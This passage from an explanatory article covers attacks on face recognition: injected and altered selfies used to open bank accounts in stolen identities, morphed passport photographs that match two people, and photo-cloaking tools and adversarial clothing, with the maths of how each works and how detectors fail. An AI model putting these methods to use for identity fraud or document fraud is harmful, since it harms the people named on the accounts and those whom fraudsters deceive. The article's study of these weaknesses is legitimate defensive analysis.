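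Prosecutors in Shanghai had brought one such case by January 2021. Two men had bought strangers' photographs and personal details and turned the photographs into short videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. They used a modified phone to feed these videos to a face check in place of the camera's images. This gave them access to the tax authority's invoicing system, where they issued false invoices through a shell company. The injection attack came years before convincing face-swapping software became cheap. It defeated an active liveness check because the check required only a few predictable movements.

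The invoices had a face value of 500 million yuan, about $76 million. Buyers use false invoices to claim expenses or tax deductions they are not entitled to, so the public loses only the unpaid tax, which is a fraction of the face value. The sellers earn a fee that is smaller still. Some later accounts wrongly give the face value as the amount the men stole.

A fraud in Hong Kong resembles the Dutch one more closely. According to Brightside, in April 2025 police there arrested eight people who had used 21 stolen identity cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts. They had merged their own faces with the photographs on the cards. About 30 of the applications succeeded, and the group used the accounts to launder money and obtain credit.

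That rate, achieved against the controls of real banks, is far higher than most of the impersonation results for physical accessories. The two can't be compared directly, because laboratories count every photograph, while police count only the applications they have traced, and they may trace successful ones more easily. The Amsterdam reports give the number of accounts opened but not the number of failed attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated from them.

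Such cases don't show how common the fraud has become. Most of the statistics come from companies that sell detectors. Brightside, which sells products in a related market, advises readers to treat the figures as a sign of which way the fraud is trending, since the companies use different methods and profit when the threat seems large.

### The people named on the accounts

The house hunters lost control of documents they had sent in good faith, and a fraudster can keep using a passport copy until the passport expires. They had no reason to look for an account they didn't know existed, so each may have found out only when the bank or the police contacted them.

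The people whose documents the man used are at risk because the bank's records show them as the customers. Dutch banks share registers of people they associate with fraud, and an entry can make it hard to open an account or get a loan elsewhere. In June 2025, Kifid, the Dutch complaints institute for financial services, partly upheld a complaint from an ABN AMRO customer whose details the bank had placed in several such registers for eight years because of how someone had used the customer's account (Kifid, 2025). Nothing indicates that this customer was a victim of identity theft, and the Amsterdam reports do not mention whether the people whose documents were used were registered. But the case shows how serious the consequences can be when an account in someone's name is misused. A person who never opened the account would have to prove that to the bank, even though its software had matched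 their face.

### Later victims and the bank

The man opened the accounts over a period of months, and criminals used them for bank-helpdesk fraud among other things, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026), which carries a report from the newspaper De Stentor. In this type of fraud, a caller poses as a bank employee, warns of suspicious activity and persuades the victim to move money to a "safe" account. An account in a house hunter's name lets the fraudster receive the money while leading the police to someone else. Verbond van Verzekeraars also mentions money laundering, and Brightside writes that security cameras filmed the man depositing large sums of cash.

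No published figure shows how much the helpdesk victims lost through these 47 accounts. In *Twee verdachten aangehouden in onderzoek naar nieuwe vorm van bankhelpdeskfraude* (2026), the Dutch police (Politie) describe a separate helpdesk fraud case in which one group took €380,000 from about 170 people in the three weeks during which investigators could see its servers. The average loss was about €2,200 per victim.

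Whether victims get their money back can depend on details they are unlikely to consider during the call, such as how they approve a payment. In January 2026 Kifid (2026) rejected a claim from an ABN AMRO customer, treating her transfer as a payment she had authorised. A caller claiming to work for Geldmaat, the company that runs Dutch cash machines, had persuaded her to move her balance to an account at another bank, from which the fraudster then removed it. In June Kifid decided in favour of a Knab customer who had also transferred money at a fraudster's urging. She said the payments had gone through without her consent, and the bank could not prove that she had approved them in the agreed way. Neither case has a known link to the Amsterdam man, but this type of fraud requires accounts like his.

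ABN AMRO's own recognised loss was just over €13,000 for 47 accounts, or less than €280 each, and the bank will recover that only if the man can pay. This figure excludes investigators' time and damage to the bank's reputation. The bank chose the check, and the people who bore the greater risk had no say in it. A bank that considered only its own losses might reasonably conclude that a better check was not worth the cost.

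### Stricter checks for everyone else

Each new test also rejects some honest people. Suppose 100,000 genuine customers and 50 fraudsters apply for accounts, and a new liveness check catches 90% of the fraudsters but wrongly rejects 1% of the genuine customers. It rejects 45 fraudsters and 1,000 honest applicants, so fewer than one in 20 of the people it rejects is a fraudster. These figures are invented, but fraudsters are rare among applicants, so any realistic numbers give a similar result. For somebody with an old phone or no branch nearby, a rejection can mean going without an account.

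These errors may affect some groups more than others. A dim room or a cheap camera gives a passive check less detail, and a coloured flash produces a weaker reflection on dark skin. A genuine applicant who is blind or cannot move their head freely may be unable to complete an active check. *A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies Across Demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) measured the overall results for 3,991 people who tried five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity document. Two of the products treated all demographic groups alike, but another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

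Their study scored the procedure as a whole, so it cannot establish whether the liveness check, the face match or the document reading caused the unequal rejections. The cause makes no practical difference to the applicant, but a bank would need rejection rates for each stage, broken down by group, to know what to repair. Two products passed, which suggests that unequal treatment is avoidable and that a bank choosing a supplier can reasonably ask for these figures.

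Fear of identity fraud is also spreading face checks beyond banking. The Dutch city of Enschede requires a face comparison at every civil-affairs counter, even for people registering a birth or reporting a death. Security.NL's *Kabinet wil biometrische scan bij uitgifte identiteitsbewijs wettelijk vastleggen* (2026) reports that the Dutch privacy regulator considers the lack of an explicit legal basis a risk, and that the government is preparing legislation to provide one. An official at the counter can at least look at a resident whom the software has wrongly rejected.

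### Signs the bank could have looked for

The man reused one thing in every application, namely his own face. Imagine that each selfie lies at an angle α from his real face, in the direction of a different victim, and that he and the victims are all unrelated. The similarity between any two of his selfies is then

cos² α

At 30 degrees, which was enough to pass in the earlier example, this gives 0.75, well above the match threshold of 0.5. A search for applicants who resemble one another might therefore have linked the accounts long before anyone noticed a man's face beside a woman's document. Mixing in more of each victim's face would lower the score, and at 45 degrees it would only just reach the threshold.

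Comparing every pair of faces among 100,000 applicants would take about five billion comparisons, so even a false accept rate of one in a million would produce about 5,000 false alarms, many of them probably involving relatives. The bank would also have to run every honest customer's face through an identification search to find a few criminals. Comparing only applications that share another feature, such as a phone or a delivery address, would reduce both problems.

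Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie* describes a safeguard that didn't depend on faces. When ABN AMRO introduced sign-up by selfie in 2015, it also asked applicants to pay one cent through iDEAL, a Dutch online payment system. An iDEAL payment comes from an existing bank account, so a thief with only a passport copy would have had to gain control of another account first. The requirement also excludes people who have no account yet, including some who most need one. Reports of the fraud do not mention whether the bank still required the payment in 2025.

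House hunters could have made copies of their identity documents less useful to fraudsters by using a Dutch government app to cover parts of them and write the purpose across each copy. But insisting on such a copy is hardest for people with the least bargaining power, because a landlord, or someone posing as one, can pick another applicant.

The bank could have required applicants to scan the chip in their passport or identity card, which a copy of the document lacks. In Dutch documents, the chip holds a digitally signed version of the holder's photograph, and many phones can read it. A fraudster with only a scan from a rental advertisement would have no chip, and one who altered the printed photograph could not change the signed one to match. This check would be less effective against a group like the one in Hong Kong, which had the physical cards, because a blended selfie can also match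 a genuine photograph. It also relies on the chip's photograph showing only the holder, and a passport office can be tricked into signing a blend of two people.

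## Passport photographs that match two people

Face morphing blends photographs of two people into one picture, called a morph, that resembles both. If one of them applies for a passport with the morph, the passport office may issue a genuine document that the other can also use. The applicant is entitled to the passport, so the name, nationality and date of birth are correct, and only the photograph is false. NIST's guidance *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) calls such a passport a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document.

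Morphing software typically finds the same landmarks in both photographs, moves them to positions in between and mixes the colours. Newer tools generate the blended face with AI. A poor morph may have shadows around the irises or oddly shaped nostrils, but a good one may have no flaw a clerk could see.

### Halfway between two faces

The angles from the first section explain how one picture can match two people. Suppose their photographs have embeddings *a* and *b*, separated by an angle θ. An ideal morph *m* would lie exactly halfway between them, so that

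cos(m, a) = cos(m, b) = cos(θ / 2)

Two strangers whose embeddings are 80 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.17, so a system with a match threshold of 0.5 easily tells them apart. The midpoint between the embeddings is 40 degrees from each and scores 0.77 against both. Even if the two embeddings were at right angles, the midpoint would score 0.71.

Real morphs only approximate this. The network computes an embedding from the finished picture, and an even mix of two faces does not necessarily land halfway between their embeddings. The camera at a border gate also takes a new picture, which differs from the one used to make the morph. Suppose the new picture scores 0.75 against the traveller's own photograph and 0.17 against the accomplice's. Its score against the ideal midpoint is then

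(0.75 + 0.17) / (2 × cos 40°) = 0.60

The traveller still gets through. A threshold of 0.65 would stop them, but it would also reject more honest travellers.

An uneven mix can also work. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that Uwe Seidel of the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, told a workshop in 2025 that taking only 30% of the facial features from a second person can be enough for a match. In the simplified geometry, a 70:30 mix of two embeddings 80 degrees apart scores 0.93 against the applicant's photograph and 0.52 against the other person's, before any allowance for a new picture at the gate. The mixed photograph would look much more like the applicant than an even mix would, so the clerk at the counter would have less reason for suspicion.

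More accurate face recognition systems tend to be more vulnerable to morphed photographs, which Busch (2023), in *Morphing Attack Detection*, calls the "morphing attack paradox". An accurate system gives strangers low similarity scores, so its operator can set a lower match threshold and still keep the false accept rate low. The lower threshold makes the system less likely to reject honest travellers, but also more likely to accept both people in a morph. A false accept rate of one in 10,000 doesn't show how often the system accepts morphs, because engineers measure that rate on unaltered pictures.

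Face recognition systems from five leading developers became much better at recognising honest people over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs fell little if at all. Mei Ngan of NIST presented these results at a European Association for Biometrics (EAB) workshop on morphing in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

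### A false reference in a genuine document

A morphed photograph has to deceive only the passport office, whereas a fraudster who alters selfies needs a new one for each account. Once the passport is issued, the traveller can show their own face at every check. A liveness check correctly finds a real person, and there is no mask or injected video to detect. The digital signature on the passport's chip is also valid, because the issuing authority signed the morph. Any border gate or bank that relies on the chip can accept the wrong person until the passport expires.

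The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets passport standards, wants each passport to belong to exactly one person. The University of Reading's *The Morphing Attack* explains that the organisation calls this the "unique link". A morphed photograph breaks the link without changing the face recognition model, whereas poisoned training data would corrupt the model. Replacing the model therefore wouldn't remove the morphed photograph, so an authority has to find the passport and cancel it.

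### From an art project to a travel service

In 2018 an activist from the German art collective Peng! applied for a passport in Berlin with a photograph that blended her face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. The office issued the passport. The activist said in Vice's *German Art Activists Get Passport Using Digitally Altered Photo of Two Women* that she had probably broken the law, but that the group's lawyers did not know which one. The interior ministry called the case a one-off. Peng! wanted to protest against government face databases, and later invited EU citizens to blend their passport photographs with those of asylum seekers. The case shows that a passport office could be deceived, but according to *Laws against morphing* (2020), it is unclear whether anyone ever crossed a border this way.

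A Czech art group, Ztohoven, had tried something similar in 2010. Twelve members blended their identity photographs and lived under one another's names. A spokesman told Vice that the state took eight years to cancel a marriage members entered into during the project.

By 2021, people were selling passports with morphed photographs. According to Busch, Slovenian police reported in September 2021 that officers at Ljubljana airport had found more than 40 cases in 12 months. Albanian customers bought Slovenian passports with photographs that combined their own faces with those of the rightful holders. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* adds that the sellers could include an itinerary to Canada via Vienna and Warsaw.

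Later figures are higher but hard to reconcile. Busch's 2023 lecture gives a total of more than 1,000 reported cases, and Science Norway attributes a similar number to border inspectors across Europe. Schwarz, Schwarz and Creutzburg (2021), in *Improving Detection of Manipulated Passport Photos*, had already cited an expert survey's estimate of 1,000 or more cases over five years in Germany alone. But when the EU-funded iMARS project asked 20 agencies in 19 countries, about half had never found a morph and the rest had found one to five, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*.

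The highest recent numbers come from a survey at a conference organised by NIST. Ten of 112 respondents reported more than 200 incidents each in 2024, and another six reported at least 50 each, for a total of at least 2,300 unless several respondents counted the same incidents. They may also have counted different kinds of fraud. Prince's *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* describes suspected morphs in applications for Australian travel permits made through a phone app. The faces of several travellers appeared inside the same man's head, above the same yellow shirt. The aim was probably to pass the app's checks on picture quality and likeness, not to share a passport. Prince could not confirm that the pictures were morphs.

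German authorities cannot settle the question, because their crime statistics do not list morphing separately. They count suspected cases under document forgery, a broad category with 87,969 recorded offences in 2025, the government told parliament in the Bundestag's *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System* (2026). Busch told a parliamentary hearing in 2020 that the known cases were essentially chance finds, made because travellers behaved suspiciously. If this is still true, the number of known cases depends more on how often travellers behave suspiciously than on how many morphs are in circulation.

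### What people and detectors miss

People find it hard to compare the faces of strangers, although they easily recognise friends in very different photographs. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde told the EAB workshop that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly mixed morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Explaining morphing to them improved their performance by only 10 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Other studies found that people who check identities for a living do no better. Robertson suggested that "super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural talent for comparing unfamiliar faces, do the first check.

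Practice does not help much either. In an experiment described in the University of Reading's *Man vs Machine*, seeing more morphs improved people's accuracy only slightly. Combining human judgement with a detector worked better than either alone. The detector can decide the cases where its result is clear, and examiners can spend their time on the rest.

Detectors come in two types. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph for traces of blending, such as unnatural skin texture or mixed noise patterns from two cameras. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at a border gate, and checks for signs that the suspect photograph contains a second person's features.

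Single-image detectors used to be almost useless at acceptable false alarm rates. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that they generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to flag 1% of genuine photographs. One detector from the University of Bologna missed only 5% of one set of morphs, but the university had also developed the method that produced them.

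The best detectors have improved greatly since then, but they still have the same weakness. In August 2025 NIST reported that single-image detection could catch up to 100% of morphs, again with 1% false alarms, if the developer had trained the detector on morphs from the same software. With unfamiliar software, the rate could fall to well below 40%. The second figure matters more to a passport office because the fraudster chooses the software. Some of the newest tools use diffusion models, a type of AI image generator, which make that choice harder to anticipate. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told the EAB workshop that morphs made with diffusion models were the hardest to detect.

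Differential detection was more consistent, with the best results between 72% and 90% across morphing programs. It depends less on the traces a particular program leaves because it compares the identities in two pictures. But a first-time applicant may have no earlier photograph on file, and a renewal applicant's earlier photograph could itself be a morph. Differential detection therefore works best at the border, after the authority has issued the passport.

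Many passport offices scan printed photographs, which can destroy the traces that single-image detectors look for. In the 2020 tests, most detectors flagged nearly all scanned photographs as morphs, including the genuine ones.

At the 2026 workshop, Ngan cited a leading differential detector that catches about 72% of morphs and flags one genuine photograph in 100. False alarms would probably outnumber correct ones. If ten of 10,000 travellers carried a morph, the detector would catch about seven and flag about 100 honest people. Ngan proposed running such detectors behind the scenes at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards, which would show how common morphs are without delaying anyone.

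A false alarm can harm honest people. If a passport office cannot rule out a morph, Ngan and Grother advise it to reject the application, keep the photograph as evidence of possible fraud and ask for a new one taken under trusted conditions. An applicant who lives far from anywhere that offers this may have to make a long trip or miss a holiday. At the border, officers may take a flagged traveller aside for a second inspection. Ageing, injury or plastic surgery can make a genuine photograph look suspicious, so people whose faces have changed most are likely to undergo these inspections more often.

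Ngan and Grother suggest that if a morph detector causes too many rejections at an airport gate, the operator could compensate by making the face recognition system less strict. This would shorten the queue but let more ordinary impostors through.

### Photographs taken under supervision

Passport offices can avoid most of these errors by taking applicants' photographs themselves. If an official supervises the photograph and the camera sends it straight to the office's computer, the applicant has no opportunity to blend in a second face. Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Hungary had adopted this approach, known as live enrolment, by 2023.

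Germany first planned to accept only photographs taken at government offices under staff supervision. The equipment would have cost an estimated €177 million, and photographers' associations objected to losing the business. The government then changed the bill so that photographers could still take passport pictures if they sent them to the office electronically.

This compromise still left room for manipulated photographs. At the hearing in October 2020, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 103. Sitzung* (2020), the consultant Roland Appel called the bill contradictory. He said that a photograph taken at the office would be safest and that nobody could rule out manipulation in a studio or in the cloud. Georg Borges, a law professor who supported the bill's aim, asked why a foreign terrorist would bother to find a German accomplice when a foreign passport would also get them into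 the country. A strict German rule can't prevent morphs in passports from countries that still accept applicants' own pictures.

The new rule took effect in May 2025, and offices stopped accepting printed photographs after the end of July. Applicants can have their picture taken at the office for €6, if the office offers this, or by a registered photographer, who uploads it to the cloud in encrypted form. By June 2026 the state printing company had installed its cameras at about 4,950 of some 6,500 office locations, but about 40% of photographs still came through the cloud.

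Encryption prevents an applicant from swapping the picture on its way to the office, but it cannot stop a photographer from altering it before the upload. A fraudster would therefore have to deceive or bribe a registered photographer, who would be easier to trace than someone editing the picture at home. This improves security, but less than supervision by an official would.

Passports already in circulation are a bigger problem. A ten-year passport issued with a printed photograph in July 2025 remains valid until 2035. Busch supports live enrolment but expects the problem to last at least ten years even so. Until then, border officers could compare a traveller's fingerprints with those stored in an EU passport. At the 2020 hearing, Busch called this the only reliable way to link such a document to its holder and recommended it when officers are suspicious. A morph does not change the fingerprints,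 so the second person would fail the comparison. Other experts at the hearing were more concerned about privacy, and Thilo Weichert feared that stored fingerprints could become a national identification number.

The German rule also burdens people who never intended to cheat. They can no longer save money by taking their own picture, and photographers usually charge between €10 and €30. Some municipalities told families that the new cameras were unsuitable for children who were under six or shorter than 1.20 metres. The government replied that the manufacturer had since improved the cameras for small children and that anybody could use them with help.

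Members of the Green parliamentary group questioned the rule because the government could not say how many morphing cases it was meant to prevent. Their criticism is fair, but supervised photographs are still a better choice for new passports than detection. A supervised photograph costs each applicant €6, while a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% puts one honest applicant in 100 under suspicion of fraud.

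### When both people agree

The house hunters in Amsterdam did not know that somebody was using their documents, but in a typical passport morph the holder and the traveller both take part willingly, so neither is likely to report it. If questioned, the holder can point out that the photograph looks like them and deny knowing about any fraud. But border records will show the holder's name for journeys they never made, and the police will look for the holder first if the traveller commits a crime.

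Whether anyone else is harmed depends on what the traveller does. Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's National Police Directorate told an iMARS workshop that morphing could facilitate labour crime, modern slavery, organised crime and terrorism. These are possible harms, whereas the Slovenian cases involved people trying to reach Canada. Busch also mentions people who try to flee Mali by buying the passport of a European citizen of similar age and skin colour. Such a traveller breaks immigration law but may not harm any individual, and Peng! openly wanted to help people in this position. If a trafficker arranges the passport, however, the traveller may not have agreed freely and may be the victim of the fraud.

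Morph detection can also harm honest travellers by raising false alarms about their passports. Ngan and Grother suggest that a border gate could skip it for passports from countries that take photographs under supervision. This would reduce the total number of false alarms, but the remaining ones would all affect citizens of other countries, who have no control over how their passport offices obtain photographs.

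## Altered photographs and clothing used to avoid being recognised

Companies copy photographs from social media and other websites to build face databases, usually without asking the people pictured. Clearview AI, an American company whose customers include police forces, had collected more than 3 billion pictures by early 2020. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) introduced a program of the same name that alters people's photographs before they post them, so that such a database stores a false reference for their face. A morphed passport photograph is also a false reference, but Fawkes users only want to avoid a search they never agreed to.

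### How Fawkes moves a face

Fawkes needs a face recognition network and a public collection of other people's pictures. It picks some people from the collection at random and averages the embeddings of each person's pictures. The target is the person whose average is farthest from the embeddings of the user's own photographs. In one illustration, Shan and colleagues paired the actress Gwyneth Paltrow with the actor Patrick Dempsey.

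The program then matches each of the user's photographs *x* with a random picture *t* of the target. Using gradients, it searches for a change *d* that makes the distance

‖e(x + d) − e(t)‖

as small as possible, where *e* is the network that produces embeddings. The change must stay within a limit on visible difference, which Shan and colleagues measured with a formula that compares the structure of two images. At the limit they chose, they could barely see the change in a full-size colour picture. Each photograph gets a different change, which makes the changes harder for a company to find and remove.

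People still recognise the user in the altered photograph, but the network places it near the target. Suppose the stored photographs now lie 80 degrees from the user's real face. A street camera then takes an ordinary picture, which lies 30 degrees from the real face in an unrelated direction. Its similarity to the stored photographs is

cos 30° × cos 80° = 0.15

Deng and colleagues measured an average angle of 67 degrees between neighbouring people. If the nearest stranger in the database lies that far from the user's real face, the stranger would score cos 30° × cos 67° = 0.34. A system with a match threshold of 0.5 would return no name, but one that always names the closest face would name the stranger.

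The target doesn't have to be in the company's database, but the method works best if many other people are. When Shan and colleagues built a system with only two people in its database, Fawkes protected the user in 68% of cases. With more than six, the rate rose above 99%.

Fawkes is a poisoning attack if a company trains its system on the altered photographs. Many large databases use a fixed network and only compare embeddings. In that case the altered photographs serve as bad references but don't change the network. Shan and colleagues mostly tested systems that learned from the photographs, while their critics focused on databases with a fixed network.

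### What the developers reported

In the 2020 tests, a system that used the same network as Fawkes never recognised the user. Protection dropped when the networks differed. Shan and colleagues restored it to at least 95% by computing the changes to the photographs on a network they had trained to resist small alterations, because changes that fool such a network are more likely to fool others.

The researchers also tested Fawkes on three commercial services with 82 photographs of one of their team, storing 50 and testing with the other 32. The ordinary version of Fawkes prevented recognition in all the test pictures on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and none on Face++. The version built on the more resistant network prevented recognition in every test picture on all three services.

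Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, thought that a test with 50 stored pictures was too small. They also objected that Shan and colleagues had checked only the first match, although police often look through a list of candidates. Their own tool, LowKey, does not choose a target. It searches for an altered picture *x′* whose embedding is as far as possible from that of the original *x*, by maximising the average over four networks of

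½ (‖e(x′) − e(x)‖² + ‖e(G(x′)) − e(x)‖²)

minus a penalty for visible differences. G blurs the picture slightly. Including a blurred copy makes the alteration smoother, so a company can't remove it just by blurring every photograph it collects.

LowKey computes its alteration on four networks, which helps it work against others. When the alteration was computed on a single network, another network could still find the right person among its 50 best matches in up to 53% of searches. When all four were used, the rate on four other networks was between 2.4% and 4.2%.

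Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on Amazon's and Microsoft's services with pictures of 530 celebrities. They altered all the stored pictures of 100 of the celebrities and then searched with unaltered ones. In the Amazon test, they also added a million pictures of other people.

| Search result | Unaltered photographs stored | Fawkes photographs stored | LowKey photographs stored |
|---|---|---|---|
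| Amazon: first match correct | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon: right person in the first 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft: first match correct | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

These results contradict the perfect scores that Shan and colleagues reported for the same two services. The size of the database probably doesn't explain the difference, because more strangers should make a wrong first match more likely and so help Fawkes. One researcher's 32 test pictures are weak evidence for a general success rate, and the services may have changed between the tests. Cherepanova and colleagues used Fawkes's own code at its strongest setting, though they were promoting a competing tool.

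A third method, from *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), cut a system's accuracy on protected people to 8%, half of what it was under an earlier method. The researchers computed the alterations with a network trained on the same face collection they used for the test. Someone posting holiday photos would not have that advantage.

### Why the protection can disappear later

Users alter a photograph once, before posting it, and cannot change the copies that companies have already saved. A company can retrain or replace its network years later. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that lasting protection is therefore impossible. A system with pictures of somebody at 20 can still recognise them at 30, so the alteration would have to fool every network that anyone runs on the pictures in those years.

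The researchers tested this argument on the same 530 celebrities. They altered every stored picture of one celebrity, measured how often the system misidentified new, unaltered pictures of that person, and repeated each test with 20 different celebrities. Fawkes and LowKey caused errors in 55% to 77% of cases against an older network called WebFace, compared with 8% for people without protection.

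A company could remove this protection immediately. Both tools were public, so the researchers could run them without needing to know how they worked internally. They used the tools to alter pictures of 265 other celebrities, then trained WebFace to recognise the original and altered versions as the same person. Afterwards, WebFace made no more errors on people who used the tools than on anybody else.

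Facial recognition operators could also defeat altered photographs by waiting for newer networks. The first version of Fawkes, which people had downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021, protected users only against the network its developers had targeted. The version released that month caused errors 100% of the time on its new target network and also worked on several older ones, but it failed against MagFace, a network published the month before.

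LowKey still worked against MagFace. It did much worse against a system that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. That system misidentified only 16% of the test pictures of LowKey users, compared with its usual error rate of 8%.

The same decline occurs outside face recognition. The researchers altered pictures of everyday objects to fool four networks available in 2015, and the networks' accuracy fell from 93% to 0%. A network from December 2015 got 36% of the altered pictures right, and one from October 2020 got 86%, compared with 97% of unaltered pictures. (A network's answer counted as right if the correct label was among its first five guesses.)

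Switching to a better tool does not help people who have already posted photographs. When the researchers altered half of a person's pictures with the first version of Fawkes and half with the second, the network that the second version had fooled completely had an error rate of only 6%. One good reference picture is enough for a search to find a match. In the earlier example, an unaltered stored picture 30 degrees from the user's real face would score cos² 30° = 0.75 against the new street picture, however many altered photographs were stored with it.

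Friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures of the user, and most adults had photographs online before Fawkes existed. A company could rely on those older pictures alone. To limit the effect of unaltered photographs, Shan and colleagues suggested removing name tags from other people's pictures. They also proposed a second account under another name, with pictures altered so that, to the network, they resemble the user's real face. The second account kept protection above 80% when half the stored photographs were unaltered, but it cannot remove those photographs from a database.

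Altering photographs can also attract attention. A detector that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained on pictures of 25 people found 99.8% of the altered pictures of 20 others, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged had been altered. Police might become suspicious of people who use such tools. Another danger is that people who would otherwise have posted nothing might share photographs because they trust the tool.

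The experiments used tidy research pictures and protected only one person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. But the researchers also counted only the first match and altered every stored picture of the protected person, and both choices favoured the user. They concede that a tool with a different, secret method for each user might prevent a company from training against it. Nobody had designed such a tool when they wrote, and it would still be vulnerable to a company that waited.

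Their argument is convincing for a large company that keeps its pictures and updates its software, but weaker for a stalker who runs an old free program on a few downloaded photographs. LowKey might protect its user from that stalker, but the user cannot find out which network the stalker has.

### Unequal protection

The tools also protect some people better than others. In *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems*, Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested LowKey and Face-Off. Face-Off, like Fawkes, moves a face towards another person's. Its alterations succeeded most often for White people, both on the network used to compute the alterations and on other networks. Microsoft's service also tended to match LowKey's altered pictures of White people to somebody else with more confidence than those of Black people.

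Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to how networks arrange faces. FaceNet groups faces by race and sex even though its developers never gave it those labels. Minority groups, with fewer faces in the training data, form tighter clusters, and the network has more trouble telling their members apart. At a setting that allowed one false match in 1,000 between people of the same race, FaceNet correctly matched pairs of photos of the same person 95.9% of the time for White people, 92.4% for Black people and 85.4% for Asian people.

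A tight cluster can weaken a disguise. Imagine a tool that moves each user's stored photograph onto their nearest neighbour's position and stops there. For a user whose neighbour is 67 degrees away, a new picture 30 degrees from the real face scores 0.34 against the altered photograph, as before. If the neighbour is only 50 degrees away, it scores

cos 30° × cos 50° = 0.56

and passes a match threshold of 0.5. The second user has become somebody else in the database but remains recognisable. These angles are invented, and real tools don't stop so neatly, but the example shows why an easy impersonation may provide poor protection.

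On FaceNet, faces from minority groups needed smaller changes to match another person, yet Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that these groups need stronger changes for protection, especially against commercial services. They suspect that small changes transfer less well to other systems. A tool could make larger changes for the people it protects poorly, but their photographs would then look worse.

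Face-Off did not reliably protect any group. In searches for the closest match among many people, at least 62.9% of the altered pictures in every group were still matched to the right person. Training FaceNet on equal numbers of people from each race, or using a method designed to make its errors more even, narrowed the gaps between groups but did not remove them. White people still had the highest success rates.

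*Fairly Private* (2023) found a partly similar pattern with simpler disguises. It measured how well software recognised people after blurring or pixelation, which remove detail instead of adding a computed change. Both methods protected women better than men and White people better than others. The worst-protected group was non-White women with pixelation, and either non-White men or non-White women with blurring, depending on the recognition software. White people's advantage therefore isn't limited to tools that compute changes with a network, so tight clusters may not fully explain it.

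This inequality is serious because the people with the least protection may have the most to fear from a search. Hill (2026) reports in the Guardian, in *'Adversarial clothing'*, that Black and Asian people in Britain are already more likely than White people to be misidentified.

### Anti-surveillance clothing

People can change what they wear after a company updates its software. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that this ability to adapt to the system in use gives an advantage to people who disguise themselves in front of a camera. They lose this advantage if the operator keeps the video and searches it again later with a better network.

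In July 2026, Hill reported that fashion companies had begun to use patterns designed to confuse cameras, as face recognition spread through Britain's public spaces. Nick Tidball, a co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, told her that such clothes could become mainstream if one celebrity wore them to a prominent event. Euronews' *Anti-tracking fashion* (2026) covers a start-up that designs clothes to foil AI cameras. The blogger rawveg writes in *The Camouflage Hoodie* (2026) that a crowdfunding campaign for such clothing closed in September. The designers in Yaacov's *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (2026) also use infrared lights and accessories that block signals.

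Adversarial Apparel's *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* advertises patterns that disrupt face recognition, body mapping and object detection. A T-shirt has little influence on face recognition because the software crops the picture to the face, so a print on the chest usually never reaches the network that compares faces. To prevent a match, the print would have to interfere earlier, for instance by stopping the software from finding a person or a face at all.

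A shirt is more likely to affect software that detects whole people or follows them from one camera to another than facial recognition. Infrared lights near the face can affect the recognition network, as the cap in *Invisible Mask* was meant to do. An accessory that blocks a phone's signal has no effect on a camera.

The experts in Hill's report warn that how well the patterns work depends on the surveillance system and the conditions. Vargas (2026), in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, agrees that the patterns confuse only certain systems and considers the clothes more useful as a statement about privacy than as protection. Tidball sees that statement as part of the appeal because the clothes encourage public debate.

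A useful independent test would film the same people with a named camera system while they wore the patterned garment, a plain one and one with a random pattern. Without the random pattern, a buyer can't tell whether the computed design works any better than an ordinary busy print. Guetta and colleagues included this comparison in their makeup study. The face paint in *Adversarial Camouflage* lost most of its predicted effect on real skin, which is a reason to distrust claims based only on digital pictures, especially for fabric, which folds and stretches as the wearer moves.

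An unusual hoodie can make its wearer easier to follow, because a guard who has seen it once may recognise it on every screen, and a witness may recognise it too.

### Protesters and offenders

In 2020 the legal scholars Kendra Albert and Jonathon Penney and the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar argued that strengthening a machine learning system against attack can threaten civil liberties. A government with face recognition that resists disguises can identify more of the people at a protest. Defences can also stop outside investigators from testing whether a model's training data included particular people. The four also warned of an arms race in which people find new disguises and governments respond with more invasive surveillance. A police force that can no longer rely on faces might track people by their phones or the way they walk.

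Radiya-Dixit and colleagues see no arms race over photographs, because users cannot respond once a company has saved their pictures. Albert and colleagues' warning therefore applies more to clothing, makeup and face paint, where both sides can keep adapting. But the warning also gives protesters a reason to be careful with disguises that work well, because if enough people used one, the authorities might ban it or buy a system that monitors more than faces.

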